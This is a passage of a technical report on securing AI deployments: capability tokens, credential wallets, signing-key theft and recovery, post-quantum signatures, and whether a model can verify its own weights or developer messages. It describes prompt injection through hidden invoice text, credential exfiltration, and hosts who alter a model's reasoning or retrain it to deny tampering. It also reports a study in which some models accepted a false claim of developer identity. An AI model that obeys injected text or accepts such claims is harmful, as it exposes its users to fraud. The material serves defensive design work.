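Short lifetimes depend on accurate clocks. In the macaroon example, the bank sets the token to expire after 30 seconds and the payments company enforces the expiry time. If the bank's clock is 40 seconds slow, the token has already expired when the bank issues it. If the clock is 40 seconds fast, the token lasts 70 seconds. A server that allows an extra minute for inaccurate clocks, as in Sharif's draft for signed calls, would accept the 30-second token for 90 seconds. The company could avoid depending on the bank's clock by sending the bank a fresh random value and accepting it for 30 seconds by its own clock.

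Software can also do a lot of harm in a short window. If a payment takes a tenth of a second, software with an unlimited token could make 300 payments in 30 seconds. This is why the example also limits the number of payments, the amount and the payee. An attacker who copied the token could still use it before the bank did, unless the token was tied to the bank's key. Expiry also doesn't reverse payments that have already gone through.

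Steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential record and later sends a message outside the company. Both actions may be permitted and both tokens valid, so the system has to remember what the agent did earlier to catch the problem.

Subramanian and Sengupta reduce the damage by separating reversible steps from irreversible ones. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to plan a trip to Paris on a $5,000 budget. The coordinating agent gives a flight-booking agent a token to reserve seats worth up to $1,500, but not to pay for them. Once the user approves the whole plan, the coordinating agent revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones for the exact payments.

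Long tasks require repeated token renewal. If the bank's software processes invoices for six hours with five-minute tokens, it needs 72 of them. Whatever requests those tokens needs its own credential that lasts for the whole job, so an attacker would want to steal that credential instead. Renewal is a safeguard only if the issuer checks each time that the job should continue.

### Revoking a token before it expires

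Suppose the clerk notices a mistake ten seconds after the bank issues a token. Revocation withdraws the permission before the token expires, but the verifier has to find out about it. Subramanian and Sengupta write that if a service can check everything about a token offline, revoking that token is extremely hard or even impossible. Checking online solves this but slows every request, and requests fail if the network does.

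| Method | What has to be online | How long a revoked permission can still work |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, no revocation | Nothing | Up to an hour |
| Five-minute tokens with renewal | The issuer, at each renewal | Up to five minutes |
| Online check of the token and those it came from | A status service, at every request | Until the next check |
| Signed revocation notices | Nothing during the check | Until the notice reaches the verifier |

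Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour and leaves a full revocation system to a later version of AIP. According to Biscuit's documentation, revocation requires records outside the token. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay of an online check is acceptable for most uses. If a token came from a chain of delegations, the service has to check every level, so longer chains take more time, but revoking the first token disables all those made from it.

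They also suggest a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents the whole set of valid tokens. Each token carries evidence that it belongs to the set. To revoke a token, the issuer removes it from the set and publishes a new value, and the old evidence then fails. The check is compact, but the verifier still needs the latest value.

*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) is designed to make revocation work entirely offline, for places such as disaster zones where networks have failed. The issuer signs a revocation notice, and a verifier ignores any token if it has a notice revoking it. Two verifiers with the same notices and the same trusted keys will always reach the same decision. But a verifier can't tell when a notice is missing, so an attacker could present a revoked token without its notice, and the verifier would accept it unless the notice had arrived some other way.

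### Keeping credentials away from the model

A model can reveal anything in its context, the text it is currently working with. If that text includes a private key or a bearer token, instructions in a malicious invoice could cause the model to send that credential to an attacker. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore propose keeping credentials in a wallet, a separate program that the model can use only through a limited set of requests.

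With a wallet, a payment would go like this:

1. The model asks the wallet to present the bank's credential to the payments company.
2. The wallet checks its own rules, including any limits on what it may disclose.
3. The wallet signs the company's random challenge and sends the evidence directly to the company.
4. The model learns only whether the request succeeded.

The wallet should give the same message for every refusal, so that an attacker can't discover its rules by trial and error. It should also limit how often the model can make requests, because many small disclosures can add up. Before changing its rules, the wallet should ask for confirmation on another device. Otherwise, an attacker could trick the user into changing them on screen.

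The wallet protects against the theft of credentials but not against their misuse. An attacker who controls the model's behaviour can't steal the key but can ask the wallet to use it. If the wallet's rules permit an €800 payment to any supplier, the model can request one to the wrong supplier. The bank would still need to restrict the payee or require the clerk's approval. Subramanian and Sengupta present the wallet as a proposal and don't report testing it against attacks.

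### Time-limited access to models and data

The same tokens can control downloads. Suppose a bank has ten minutes to download the lab's 60-gigabyte model, which takes eight minutes at one gigabit per second. When the token expires, the bank can't download the model again or get later versions, but it can keep using its copy for years. Revoking the token wouldn't affect the copy either.

The lab could encrypt the weights and have its server stop issuing the decryption key to the bank after a month. But the bank has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and because it controls the machine, it could save the decrypted weights on the first day.

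To prevent this, the lab would need hardware that runs the model without letting the bank read its memory. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for sensitive data, in which the owner checks that unmodified software is running in a protected environment before sending it. The protected software could stop the model after a month, provided it got the time from a source the bank couldn't alter.

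The lab could also keep the weights on its own servers and check a token with every request. Expiry would then stop new responses, but the bank would keep the ones it already had. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a customer can copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions and using the answers. A month of access might therefore be enough to train an imitation that keeps working after the token expires.

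Data are just as hard to take back. If a hospital gives a company one day to download patient records, expiry stops the company from downloading more after that. It doesn't delete the files the company saved or change a model already trained on them. The hospital can require deletion in a contract and ask the company to sign a statement that it has complied, but it would have to take the company's word that no copies remain.

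## Managing the signing keys

Signed models, tool calls and capability tokens all depend on private keys that only the right people can use. If an attacker copies the lab's key, the bank's tool will accept any model the attacker signs with it. The lab has to decide where to keep the key, who may use it, and what to do if someone steals it. It also has to plan for someone breaking the signature scheme, because people may still be loading the model in ten years.

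### Four ways to hold a key

The documentation for version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's model-signing tool (October 2025) covers keys in files, keys in secure hardware and one-use keys tied to a login. A publisher can also use separate software to split a key among several people.

| Arrangement | What a thief gains | How the lab notices | How the lab recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key file | The key, for use anywhere and with any claimed date | Often only when a false model turns up | Revoke the key and get a new one to every user |
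| Organisation's key in secure hardware | Signatures on request, while the intruder can reach the device | The device's records don't match the list of releases | Cut off access and tell users which signatures to reject |
| One-use key tied to a login | Signatures in the engineer's name, while the login works | Unexpected entries in the public log | Recover the account and tell users which entries to reject |
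| Key shared so that any 3 of 5 people can sign | Nothing from one or two shares | A holder reports a lost share or an odd request | Replace all the shares |

A signing key stored in a file is the easiest kind to set up and to steal. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. Forgotten copies may also remain in backups, on build servers and on former engineers' laptops.

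A hardware security module is a device that generates a key internally and signs on request without releasing the key. Sigstore's tool connects to these devices through a standard interface called PKCS #11. The device can't check whether a manifest is legitimate, so an intruder on the lab's build server could have it sign the manifest of a poisoned model. The tool can read the device's PIN from a file, which makes automatic signing easier but also makes it easier for the intruder to use the device.

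In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers altered the software before the company's own process signed it, so better protection for the signing key wouldn't have stopped them. CoSAI nonetheless cites the attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak.

### Splitting a key

Sharing a key usually relies on a simple fact about curves. Two points determine a straight line, but one point doesn't. With tiny numbers, a key that any two of three people can use looks like this:

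```
private key:       sk = 7
secret line:       f(x) = 7 + 3x  (mod 11),  so f(0) = sk
shares:            f(1) = 10     f(2) = 2     f(3) = 5
holders 1 and 2:   2·f(1) − f(2) = 20 − 2 = 18 = 7  (mod 11)
```

Someone who steals only the first share learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line through that point. Requiring three people instead of two means using a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

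If the holders combined their shares on one computer, malware there could copy the whole key. Threshold signature schemes avoid this by having each holder compute part of the signature from their own share. The parts combine into an ordinary signature, so the bank doesn't need new software to verify it.

After losing a share, the holders can switch to a different line with the same starting point. For example, f(x) = 7 + 5x gives the shares 1, 6 and 0. A thief who combined the old first share with the new second one would get 2·10 − 6 = 14, or 3 modulo 11, which is the wrong key. Switching works only if the thief hasn't already collected enough shares and the other holders delete their old ones. The lab needs enough holders available for every signature, so splitting the key suits rare, important signings better than daily releases.

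### Where the risk goes when keys last ten minutes

An attacker gains little by stealing one of Sigstore's one-use keys, because its certificate expires after ten minutes. The account an engineer uses to obtain certificates is a more useful target. Sigstore's tool accepts logins from Google, GitHub and Microsoft, so the security of the lab's signatures depends on how well the engineer protects that account and the provider protects its own systems. Someone who could forge the provider's login tokens could sign as any of its users.

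Programs can also sign, using identities from services such as GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs. A GitHub Actions identity consists of the repository, the branch and the file that describes the job. Anyone who can edit that file on that branch can change what the job signs, so the lab has to treat everyone with that permission as a possible signer.

A lab that doesn't want to rely on these companies can run its own copy of Sigstore, with its own certificate authority and log. It then has to guard the authority's key, which lasts for years. The public service has long-lived keys too, but specialists look after them.

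For most small publishers this is probably a good trade. Google is likely to notice a suspicious login sooner than a university group would notice that someone had copied a file. Meiklejohn and colleagues say that short-lived certificates avoid the need for revocation, but this is true only of the keys. If a thief signs a model during those ten minutes, the signature stays valid after the certificate expires, and someone still has to tell users to reject it.

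### A theft on day 10

Suppose the lab signs models with a long-lived key. An attacker copies the key on day 10, and the lab discovers the theft and revokes the key on day 40. By then both have signed models with it, and the attacker can still sign more.

The decision about which signatures to keep depends on evidence of when each one was made. A signer can claim any date. An independent timestamp service instead signs a digest of the signature together with the current time:

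```
T = Sign(sk_T, H(s) ‖ time)
```

The attacker doesn't have sk_T, so a signature made on day 25 can't get a timestamp from day 5. A transparency log that records times provides similar evidence. The results for four models are:

| Model | Signed on | Date claimed by the signer | Without independent times | With independent times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's version 1 | Day 5 | Day 5 | Reject | Keep |
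| Lab's version 2 | Day 20 | Day 20 | Reject | Reject until the lab confirms it |
| Attacker's first model | Day 25 | Day 5 | Reject | Reject |
| Attacker's second model | Day 50 | Day 5 | Reject | Reject |

Without independent timestamps, the bank can't distinguish version 1 from the attacker's backdated models, so it has to reject everything the key ever signed. The lab must then check each past release against its own records and re-sign it with a new key. With independent timestamps, the lab has to do this only for releases since day 10.

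The lab also has to work out when the theft happened. If it used day 40 as the cut-off, users would still trust the attacker's first model. If the investigators can't tell exactly when the attacker got in, the safe cut-off is the last day they are sure nobody else had the key.

If an attacker took over the engineer's account on day 10, Sigstore's log would record every false signature. The lab could check the entries, confirm version 2 and publish the digests of the attacker's models. Sigstore's documented commands take an expected identity or public key but show no option for a cut-off date, so the bank would probably have to add that rule itself.

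### Models on offline machines

On day 26, a bank employee copies the attacker's first model to a machine with no network connection. The machine verifies the signature every time it loads the model, and the check still passes after day 40 because the files, the signature and the stored public key still match.

Someone has to bring the machine an updated list of revoked keys. If an employee does this every 30 days and last did it on day 39, the next delivery is on day 69. By then, the machine will have run the attacker's model for 43 days, including 29 after the lab discovered the theft. The machine could block all models from loading when its list is more than 30 days old, but one missed delivery would then block legitimate models too.

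The same delivery should include the lab's new signature on version 2. Otherwise the machine will reject a genuine model once it receives notice that the lab has revoked the old key. For version 1, the bank's own records may be enough, even without an independent timestamp. If they show that the bank checked the same digest on day 7, the bank knows the file predates the theft.

Revocation also doesn't automatically extend to models derived from the attacker's model. If the bank has fine-tuned that model and signed the result with its own key, the bank's signature stays valid. To find such models, the bank would have to search its build records for every model that lists the digest of the attacker's model as an input.

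### How a verifier first learns the right key

Protecting a lab's private key does not help a bank that has the wrong public key for the lab. The bank could accept the public key that comes with its first download and remember it. This method, called trust on first use, detects a later change of key. But if the first download came from an impostor, the impostor's later models would pass the bank's signature checks and the lab's would fail.

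The bank can reduce this risk by getting the key from sources that an attacker would have to compromise separately, such as the lab's website and a signed contract. It can also check the log's history. If an identity has signed the lab's known models for two years, an impostor can't easily reproduce that record, because nobody can backdate entries in an honestly run log.

Labs also have to replace their keys from time to time, which is called rotation. Using a new key each year limits how many models a single theft affects. In a planned rotation, the lab can sign the new public key with the old private key, so that users who trust the old key can accept the new one automatically. This method is dangerous after a theft, because the attacker can also use the old key to sign a new key of their own.

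The usual answer is a separate recovery key that the lab keeps offline and uses only to announce changes. Splitting this key among several people makes sense because they rarely need to use it. After the theft in the example, they might sign this notice:

```
current signing key:   pk2
revoked:               pk1, stolen on day 10
still valid:           signatures by pk1 with an independent time before day 10
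also valid:            version 2, digest d2
notice number:         7
```

The bank needs to know only the recovery key in advance. The notice number lets it reject an older notice that an attacker resends to bring back pk1.

### Renamed and abandoned accounts

A stranger can take over an account without stealing a password. Suppose an engineer signs as release@lab.example, and the lab later closes and stops paying for its web domain. Someone else buys the domain, recreates the email address and uses it to log in. If the identity provider confirms the address, Sigstore will issue that person certificates for the identity the lab used.

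The lab's old signatures remain good evidence about its old models, but the new owner can sign new models that look like a surprise release from the lab. People have bought expired domains listed in training datasets to test a similar attack, and the npm flaw exposed packages through abandoned GitHub repositories.

Before a lab closes, it should announce the date of its last signature so that users can reject any later ones. It should also keep paying for the domain as long as people use its models. Providers can help by giving each account a permanent number that they never reuse, but this works only if verifiers check the number as well as the name.

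Renaming causes the opposite problem, where an honest publisher's new signatures fail. Before a lab moves to a new account, it can use its old identity to sign a notice naming the new one. The bank should confirm the notice through another channel, since a thief with the old login could sign one too.

### What publishers have done in practice

Hugging Face has long let publishers use keys they manage themselves to sign commits, the sets of changes that make up a repository's history. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of models on the platform used this feature. The Python registry PyPI offered signatures based on PGP, an older system in which people also manage their own keys. Few developers used them and many of the signatures could not be verified, so PyPI removed support in 2023.

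Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, also measured how many signatures were sound:

| Registry | Approach to signing | Sound signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub (packaged programs) | Dedicated tools | 100% |
| Maven Central (Java) | Required | 68.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | Discouraged | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face (models) | No position | 20.2% |

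Signatures failed because keys had expired, publishers had revoked them, or publishers had never put the public key where users could find it. Even a valid signature on Hugging Face covered only one set of changes, and unsigned changes could come before or after it.

Schorlemmer and colleagues found that registries influenced signing more than any other factor in the study. Nearly every publisher signed when the registry required it. News of major attacks had no visible effect. Publishers who signed a package once usually continued. This suggests that a hub could get more publishers to sign by building signing into its upload tool than by publishing advice.

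The 2% figure is out of date. It predates NVIDIA's decision to sign every model in its catalogue, and it counts signed commits instead of signed manifests, so it doesn't show how many models are signed today. The 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens also date from 2023. Meiklejohn and colleagues add that some maintainers can upload to hundreds of models, so a single leaked token can put many models at risk.

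Attackers still target credentials. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the intruder harvested credentials from the hub's systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, whose models were responsible, said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

### When the signature scheme fails

A thief has to steal keys one publisher at a time, but if mathematicians find a way to compute a scheme's private keys from its public ones, every publisher that uses the scheme loses all its keys at once, even those it has already deleted.

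One-use keys are also vulnerable if someone later breaks the signature scheme, because their public keys remain in the log. Suppose the lab signs a model in 2026 and someone breaks the scheme in 2035. An attacker could compute the private key from the public key in the 2026 certificate and sign a poisoned model. The forged signature would still need a timestamp from the ten minutes in 2026 when the certificate was valid. But if the timestamp service had used the same scheme, the attacker could forge the timestamp too.

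The lab can prepare by signing the manifest again with a stronger scheme and getting a new timestamp before the old scheme fails:

```
2026:   s1 = Sign_old(manifest)
2028:   s2 = Sign_new(manifest)
        T  = Timestamp_new( H(manifest ‖ s1 ‖ s2), 2028 )
```

In 2035, the timestamp T will show that the lab's signature s1 already existed in 2028, when only the lab could have made it. If the lab has closed by 2028, an archive or the bank can get a timestamp for s1 without the lab's help. A timestamp made after the signature scheme fails would not rule out forgery, because it would show only that s1 existed in 2035.

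Re-signing takes little compute as long as the hash function is still secure, because the lab only has to sign a manifest of a few kilobytes. If SHA-256 were failing, the lab would have to hash every file again with a different function. Offline machines need the new signatures and new software to verify them.

### Post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could break RSA and ECDSA, so NIST has standardised replacements. According to NIST, they include one standard based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and two based on hashes. The lattice-based scheme is called ML-DSA. The hash-based schemes build on an idea that is simple enough to show:

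```
private key:   256 pairs of random numbers       (a1, b1), …, (a256, b256)
public key:    the digest of every number        H(a1), H(b1), …
to sign:       for bit i of the message digest, reveal ai if it is 0, bi if it is 1
to verify:     hash each revealed number and compare it with the public key
```

A forger would have to find a number that hashes to a given digest, which a secure hash function prevents. Each key can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal numbers that a forger could mix with those from the first. NIST's standards use more efficient versions of this scheme and combine many such keys in Merkle trees.

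One of the hash-based standards requires the signer to track which keys it has used, and restoring an old backup could cause the signer to reuse one. The other doesn't require this, but its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical ECDSA signature. That size is a burden for websites, which send signatures with every new connection, but it is negligible for a 60-gigabyte model.

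Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that organisations have adopted post-quantum signatures more slowly than post-quantum encryption. Encryption seemed more urgent because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. Some systems have started to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates. Switching to post-quantum signatures is more urgent for models that people will verify for years than for website logins that last a few seconds.

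### The withdrawal of HAWK

New schemes can fail too. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists it among the nine candidates that reached the third round of a search for additional post-quantum signatures.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, working with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, developed a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it reduces the expected number of steps needed to find the private key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

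The larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended security would require doubling the key length, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no publisher had to replace any signatures. Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can check that the attack code recovers keys and signs chosen messages.

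### An unnamed weakness

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December names no algorithms. It therefore isn't evidence that ECDSA, RSA or any other particular scheme for signing models is broken, and publishers can't tell from it whether their keys are affected.

The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems to NIST's post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are moving critical systems first.

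The weaknesses behind the joint statement are separate from the lattice results that Anthropic published a few days earlier. Those results concern the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that they fall far short of breaking ML-DSA. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest version. Its advantage grows with the size of each component of the lattice, but ML-DSA keeps that size fixed and adds components to increase security.

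However, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group expects the attack to improve and that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. The group still recommends moving to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. It advises adopters to choose the highest security level they can support and to make algorithms easy to replace.

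Ryan told organisations already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. The NSA's call on 2 December for faster migration mainly concerns systems that still use older schemes, so it doesn't conflict with this advice. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that federal agencies have until 2030 to finish migrating.

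### What a publisher can do with current tools

Version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's model-signing tool doesn't make it easy to migrate to post-quantum signatures. For keys in secure hardware, it accepts only three elliptic curves (P-256, P-384 and P-521), and a large quantum computer could break all of them. Sigstore's default is ECDSA with P-256, and the tool's documentation lists no post-quantum option.

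A lab that wants more protection now could use a separate program to sign the same manifest with ML-DSA or a hash-based scheme and publish both signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages such hybrids when the schemes rest on different mathematics. The bank would then apply this rule:

```
accept only if   Verify_ECDSA(pk1, manifest, s1)
           and   Verify_hash-based(pk2, manifest, s2)
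```

An attacker would have to break both schemes to forge a release. If the bank accepted either signature alone, breaking the weaker scheme would be enough.

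## Whether a model can verify its own provenance

The bank checks signatures with a program outside the model, but it would be useful if the model could check them itself. For example, an invoice might contain hidden text that claims to come from the lab and tells the model to ignore its payment limit. If the model could tell that the lab hadn't written the text, the attack would fail.

A model might want to answer three questions of this kind:

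- Are these my published weights?
- Who runs me?
- Did this message come from my developer?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A thief could run the genuine weights, and the lab could send a genuine message to an altered copy.

### Why a file can't contain its own digest

It might seem that the lab could simply store the model's digest inside the model. But writing the digest into the file changes the file, which changes the digest. If A and B are the parts of the file before and after the digest, the lab needs a value v for which

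```
H(A ‖ v ‖ B) = v
```

With SHA-256, each guess has a 1 in 2^256 chance of working, so the search is hopeless. For more than a third of files, no value works.

A file can contain a shortened version of its own digest. If the digest goes at the end of the file, a laptop could match its first eight hexadecimal digits in about 4 billion guesses, which takes minutes. But an attacker could do the same for an altered file. Some file formats instead store a digest of everything in the file except the digest itself. This catches accidental damage, but someone who alters the file on purpose can also replace the digest. Training the model to recite its digest fails because training changes the weights, and therefore the digest.

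A public key avoids the circularity because the lab can choose it before finishing the files. The lab puts the public key in the model, signs the finished files and stores the signature separately. However, an attacker could replace both the public key and the signature, so the bank still has to learn the lab's real key from another source.

### The argument against self-verification

The hardware uses a model's weights to process text, but the model receives only the text as input, not the weight file. For a model to receive the digest of its own weights, another program has to compute the digest and put it in the text. The host controls both that program and the text, so a dishonest host can report a match whatever the file contains.

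This defeats the model in two different ways, depending on what the host has changed. Let W be the genuine weights, W′ an altered copy and x the text, including any claims about digests and signatures:

```
honest host, genuine weights:       y = F(W, x)
dishonest host, genuine weights:    y = F(W, x)
dishonest host, altered weights:    y = F(W′, x)
```

The first two lines are identical. If a dishonest host supplies the same text as an honest one, the model does the same computation and gives the same answer, so it can't determine who is running it. In the third line the computation is different, and the model might in principle detect the change. But detection would depend on the altered weights, and whoever altered them could have trained the model to report that nothing was wrong.

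Parts of this argument have appeared before. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) suggests that a provider could send a hash of the weights with each run, but says this works well only when users trust the provider to report it faithfully. A LessWrong post, *Can AIs be shown their messages aren't tampered with*, asks how a model could detect changes to its own earlier notes. The discussion points out that a model can't necessarily trust its hardware or its weights, and that humans control everything in its context. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) similarly notes that developers have extensive control over what their models see and believe.

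The argument doesn't apply when the host is honest. If an intruder on the hub had altered the weights, the bank's model could run the model-signing tool on its own files and report that verification failed. But an altered model might misreport the result, so the bank should send the result directly to the program that loads the model, which makes the model's involvement in the check unnecessary.

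### Keys, secrets and signature checks inside the model

The lab could train the model to memorize the lab's public key. A host that controls only the text can't erase the key from the weights. But the key is useful only if something checks signatures with it. If the model uses a tool for this, the host relays the result and can fake it. A host that can retrain the model can also teach it a different key.

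Another idea is to hide a secret phrase in the weights and have the lab include it in its messages. But the host sees the phrase the first time the lab uses it, and can then add it to any message. A host with the weights could also search them for the phrase.

The phrase also doesn't show that the weights are unaltered, because a fine-tuned copy might still reproduce it. A host could even keep both versions, sending the lab's test questions to the genuine model and everything else to the altered one.

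Giving the model a private key fails too, because the host can read every number in the model. The LessWrong post describes this problem, which its author ran into while building a personal knowledge base where models could leave notes for later sessions. Signatures would reveal whether the author had changed the notes only if the author couldn't get the signing key, but the model had nowhere to keep a key out of the author's reach.

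The model might instead check the signature without a tool. The simple hash-based scheme described earlier requires 256 hashes, and each SHA-256 hash of a short input has 64 rounds of about 30 operations on 32-bit numbers, so the check takes roughly half a million operations. A model that got 99.999% of them right would have less than a 1% chance of completing the check without a mistake. Most mistakes would make it reject a genuine signature.

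The lab could avoid this by building the check into the network. The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed contains such a check, which shows that a neural network can verify signatures. An unaltered model with a built-in check could recognise the lab's messages, and a host without the lab's private key couldn't forge one.

This is the most promising of the three ideas, and it would stop anyone who can only add text, such as a supplier who hides instructions in an invoice. A dishonest host has more options:

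- **It can replay an old message.** The model might ask the lab to sign a fresh random number, but the host supplies the randomness that the model uses to write. It can rerun a recorded conversation so that the model asks for the same number again.
- **It can edit the model's reasoning.** Models write out long calculations as text and then read them back. The host can insert a line stating that the signature is valid, a weakness that the LessWrong discussion also notes.
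- **It can change the computation.** The host can alter the weights that perform the check, or change the result while the model is running.

A comment under the post proposes evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's key. To fake an earlier date for a message recorded in the Bitcoin blockchain, an attacker would have to redo all the computation added to the chain since that date. The model would only need to know that faking the chain would take more computation than its host could perform, not that the chain was the real one. But the model would still have to check the hashes without the host's help, and the record would show when a message existed, not who wrote it.

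### A stolen model with valid signatures

Suppose an intruder copies the lab's model, along with its manifest and signature, and runs it on a private server. Every file matches the manifest, and the signature verifies with the lab's real key. If the model could read its own weights, it would correctly conclude that they were genuine.

None of this evidence shows who has the model, because a signature describes bytes, and the thief's copy has the same bytes as a customer's. If the lab revoked the signature, every customer's copy would fail its checks, but the thief could stop checking. Thakur and Khoury's ancestry test might help the lab show that a copy came from its model, but they state that it doesn't establish ownership.

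A lab could train a model to work only when it receives a recent signed permission. But a thief who runs the stolen model controls the server's clock, so they could make an old permission look recent indefinitely. The thief could also retrain the model to work without a permission. Encrypting the weights protects the model better, as long as the decryption key goes only to approved machines.

### Messages from the developer

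Developers sometimes have reason to tell a model something it should believe. Forethought gives the example of a company offering a model a deal that would benefit both sides. The company routinely lies to its models during tests, so a model might reasonably treat a genuine offer as another test.

One proposed solution is a reserved phrase. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that a developer choose a string and commit to being honest whenever it appears, except in the text used for pre-training. Forethought, which credits the idea of an honesty policy to Lukas Finnveden, drafts a version that puts the honest statement between a pair of tags. The company would use the tags rarely, and a model shouldn't take their absence as a sign of deception.

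The string works like a password, so the company has to prevent unauthorised use, and Forethought's draft includes a promise to do this. A company that runs its own models can remove the string from everything its users write. It can't do this for a model the bank runs, because the bank can type the string itself.

A signature would let software at the bank check that a message really came from the lab:

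```
lab:       s = Sign(sk, message ‖ recipient ‖ expiry date ‖ message number)
gateway:   verify s with the lab's public key
           check the recipient, the expiry date and the message number
           remove the reserved tags from all other text
           put the message between the tags
```

The gateway is a program that handles all text before the model reads it. A supplier can't use an invoice to impersonate the lab, because the invoice has no valid signature and the gateway strips out any tags in it. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a related method for ordinary prompts, in which software hashes each prompt's content, origin and metadata and can reject prompts that fail the check. In both cases the software runs on the host's machines, so a dishonest host can bypass it.

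Without such software, a model may invent its own test. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that only a developer could answer, and answered them in detail using public information and general engineering knowledge.

| Model | Did it write a test? | Its conclusion |
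|---|---|---|
| Claude | No | Can't verify |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Can't verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Accepted the user as its developer |

The models that accepted the claim had no record to check the answers against, so they could judge only whether the answers sounded expert. ChatGPT correctly said that the answers could show knowledge but not identity.

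The mistake did less damage than it might have. Qwen and Mistral wrote that the new status gave the user no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets such as passwords for other systems. The study was small, with one staged conversation per model, so it doesn't show how often each model would make the mistake. Abbas and Xu recommend that identity always come from a separate security system, and that nothing a model writes be able to change a user's permissions.

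### What models can report about themselves

Llama 3.2 also gave an unreliable account of where it was running. After accepting the user as its developer, it claimed to see its own settings and described cloud servers running Linux on NVIDIA hardware, but Abbas and Xu were running it on a Windows computer.

A model's statement about its maker is no better as evidence, because it comes from the model's training and prompt, and the host can change both. The bank could fine-tune its model on a few hundred answers that name the bank as the maker, and the model would probably give that answer from then on.

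A model might still be able to sense that something had changed inside it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested this on eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights. The basic procedure was:

1. Run the model normally on a question from a standard benchmark.
2. Run it again while altering some of its activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes as it processes text.
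3. Ask the model whether its computation has changed.
4. Repeat the test without altering anything, as a control.

The control matters because a model that always answers "yes" would be right about every altered run, even though its answer doesn't depend on whether anything changed. Ferrara therefore used AUROC to measure how well the answers separated altered runs from controls. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher "something changed" rating than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

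Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored about 0.5007. This was enough data for Ferrara to rule out an effect larger than 0.15 percentage points.

The models failed even though the activations of at least two of them contained information about the alterations. Ferrara trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read those activations. It could tell whether an alteration was present 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. Ferrara also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations. The fine-tuned model correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 controls, even though the kinds of alteration tested hadn't appeared in its training.

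One untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower when its activations had been altered. This difference weakly distinguished altered from unaltered activations (AUROC 0.647).

Earlier work by Lindsey found models more able to notice changes to their own activations. As Ferrara describes it, Lindsey added an activation pattern associated with a particular concept to a large model, which sometimes reported that something unusual was happening and occasionally named the concept. The production models Lindsey tested raised no false alarms in 100 control trials.

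These results are compatible because Lindsey found an occasional ability in larger models, while Ferrara tested smaller ones and leaves the question open for larger or specially trained models. Later studies that Ferrara reviews cast some doubt on the ability, since models detect a change much more reliably than they identify it, and the change itself can make a model more likely to say "yes". Models also can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a manipulated prompt, a difference that is important when a model has to determine what its host has done.

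Even a perfect score on Ferrara's test wouldn't show that a model could detect replaced weights. Ferrara's software temporarily changes activations but not weights, so an intact model is judging a disturbance in its own computation. If someone replaces the weights, no intact model remains to compare the new computation with the old one, and the new activations are normal for the altered model.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples was enough to train the model to report alterations accurately. An attacker who can change the weights could presumably train a model to deny alterations just as easily.

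### Hardware attestation

Someone outside the model can get much better evidence. With hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software and data on a machine. The processor runs the model in a protected environment, the same kind of isolated memory that Atlas uses for training. Suppose the lab wants the bank to run a secret model without being able to copy it. Simplified, the procedure is:

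```
lab, in advance:       C = Encrypt(k, W)
processor:             m = H(the software that will run the model)
that software:         d = H(C)
lab:                   sends a fresh random number n
processor:             q = Sign(sk_chip, m ‖ d ‖ n ‖ pk_env)
lab:                   verifies q and checks m, d and n
                       sends Encrypt(pk_env, k)
```

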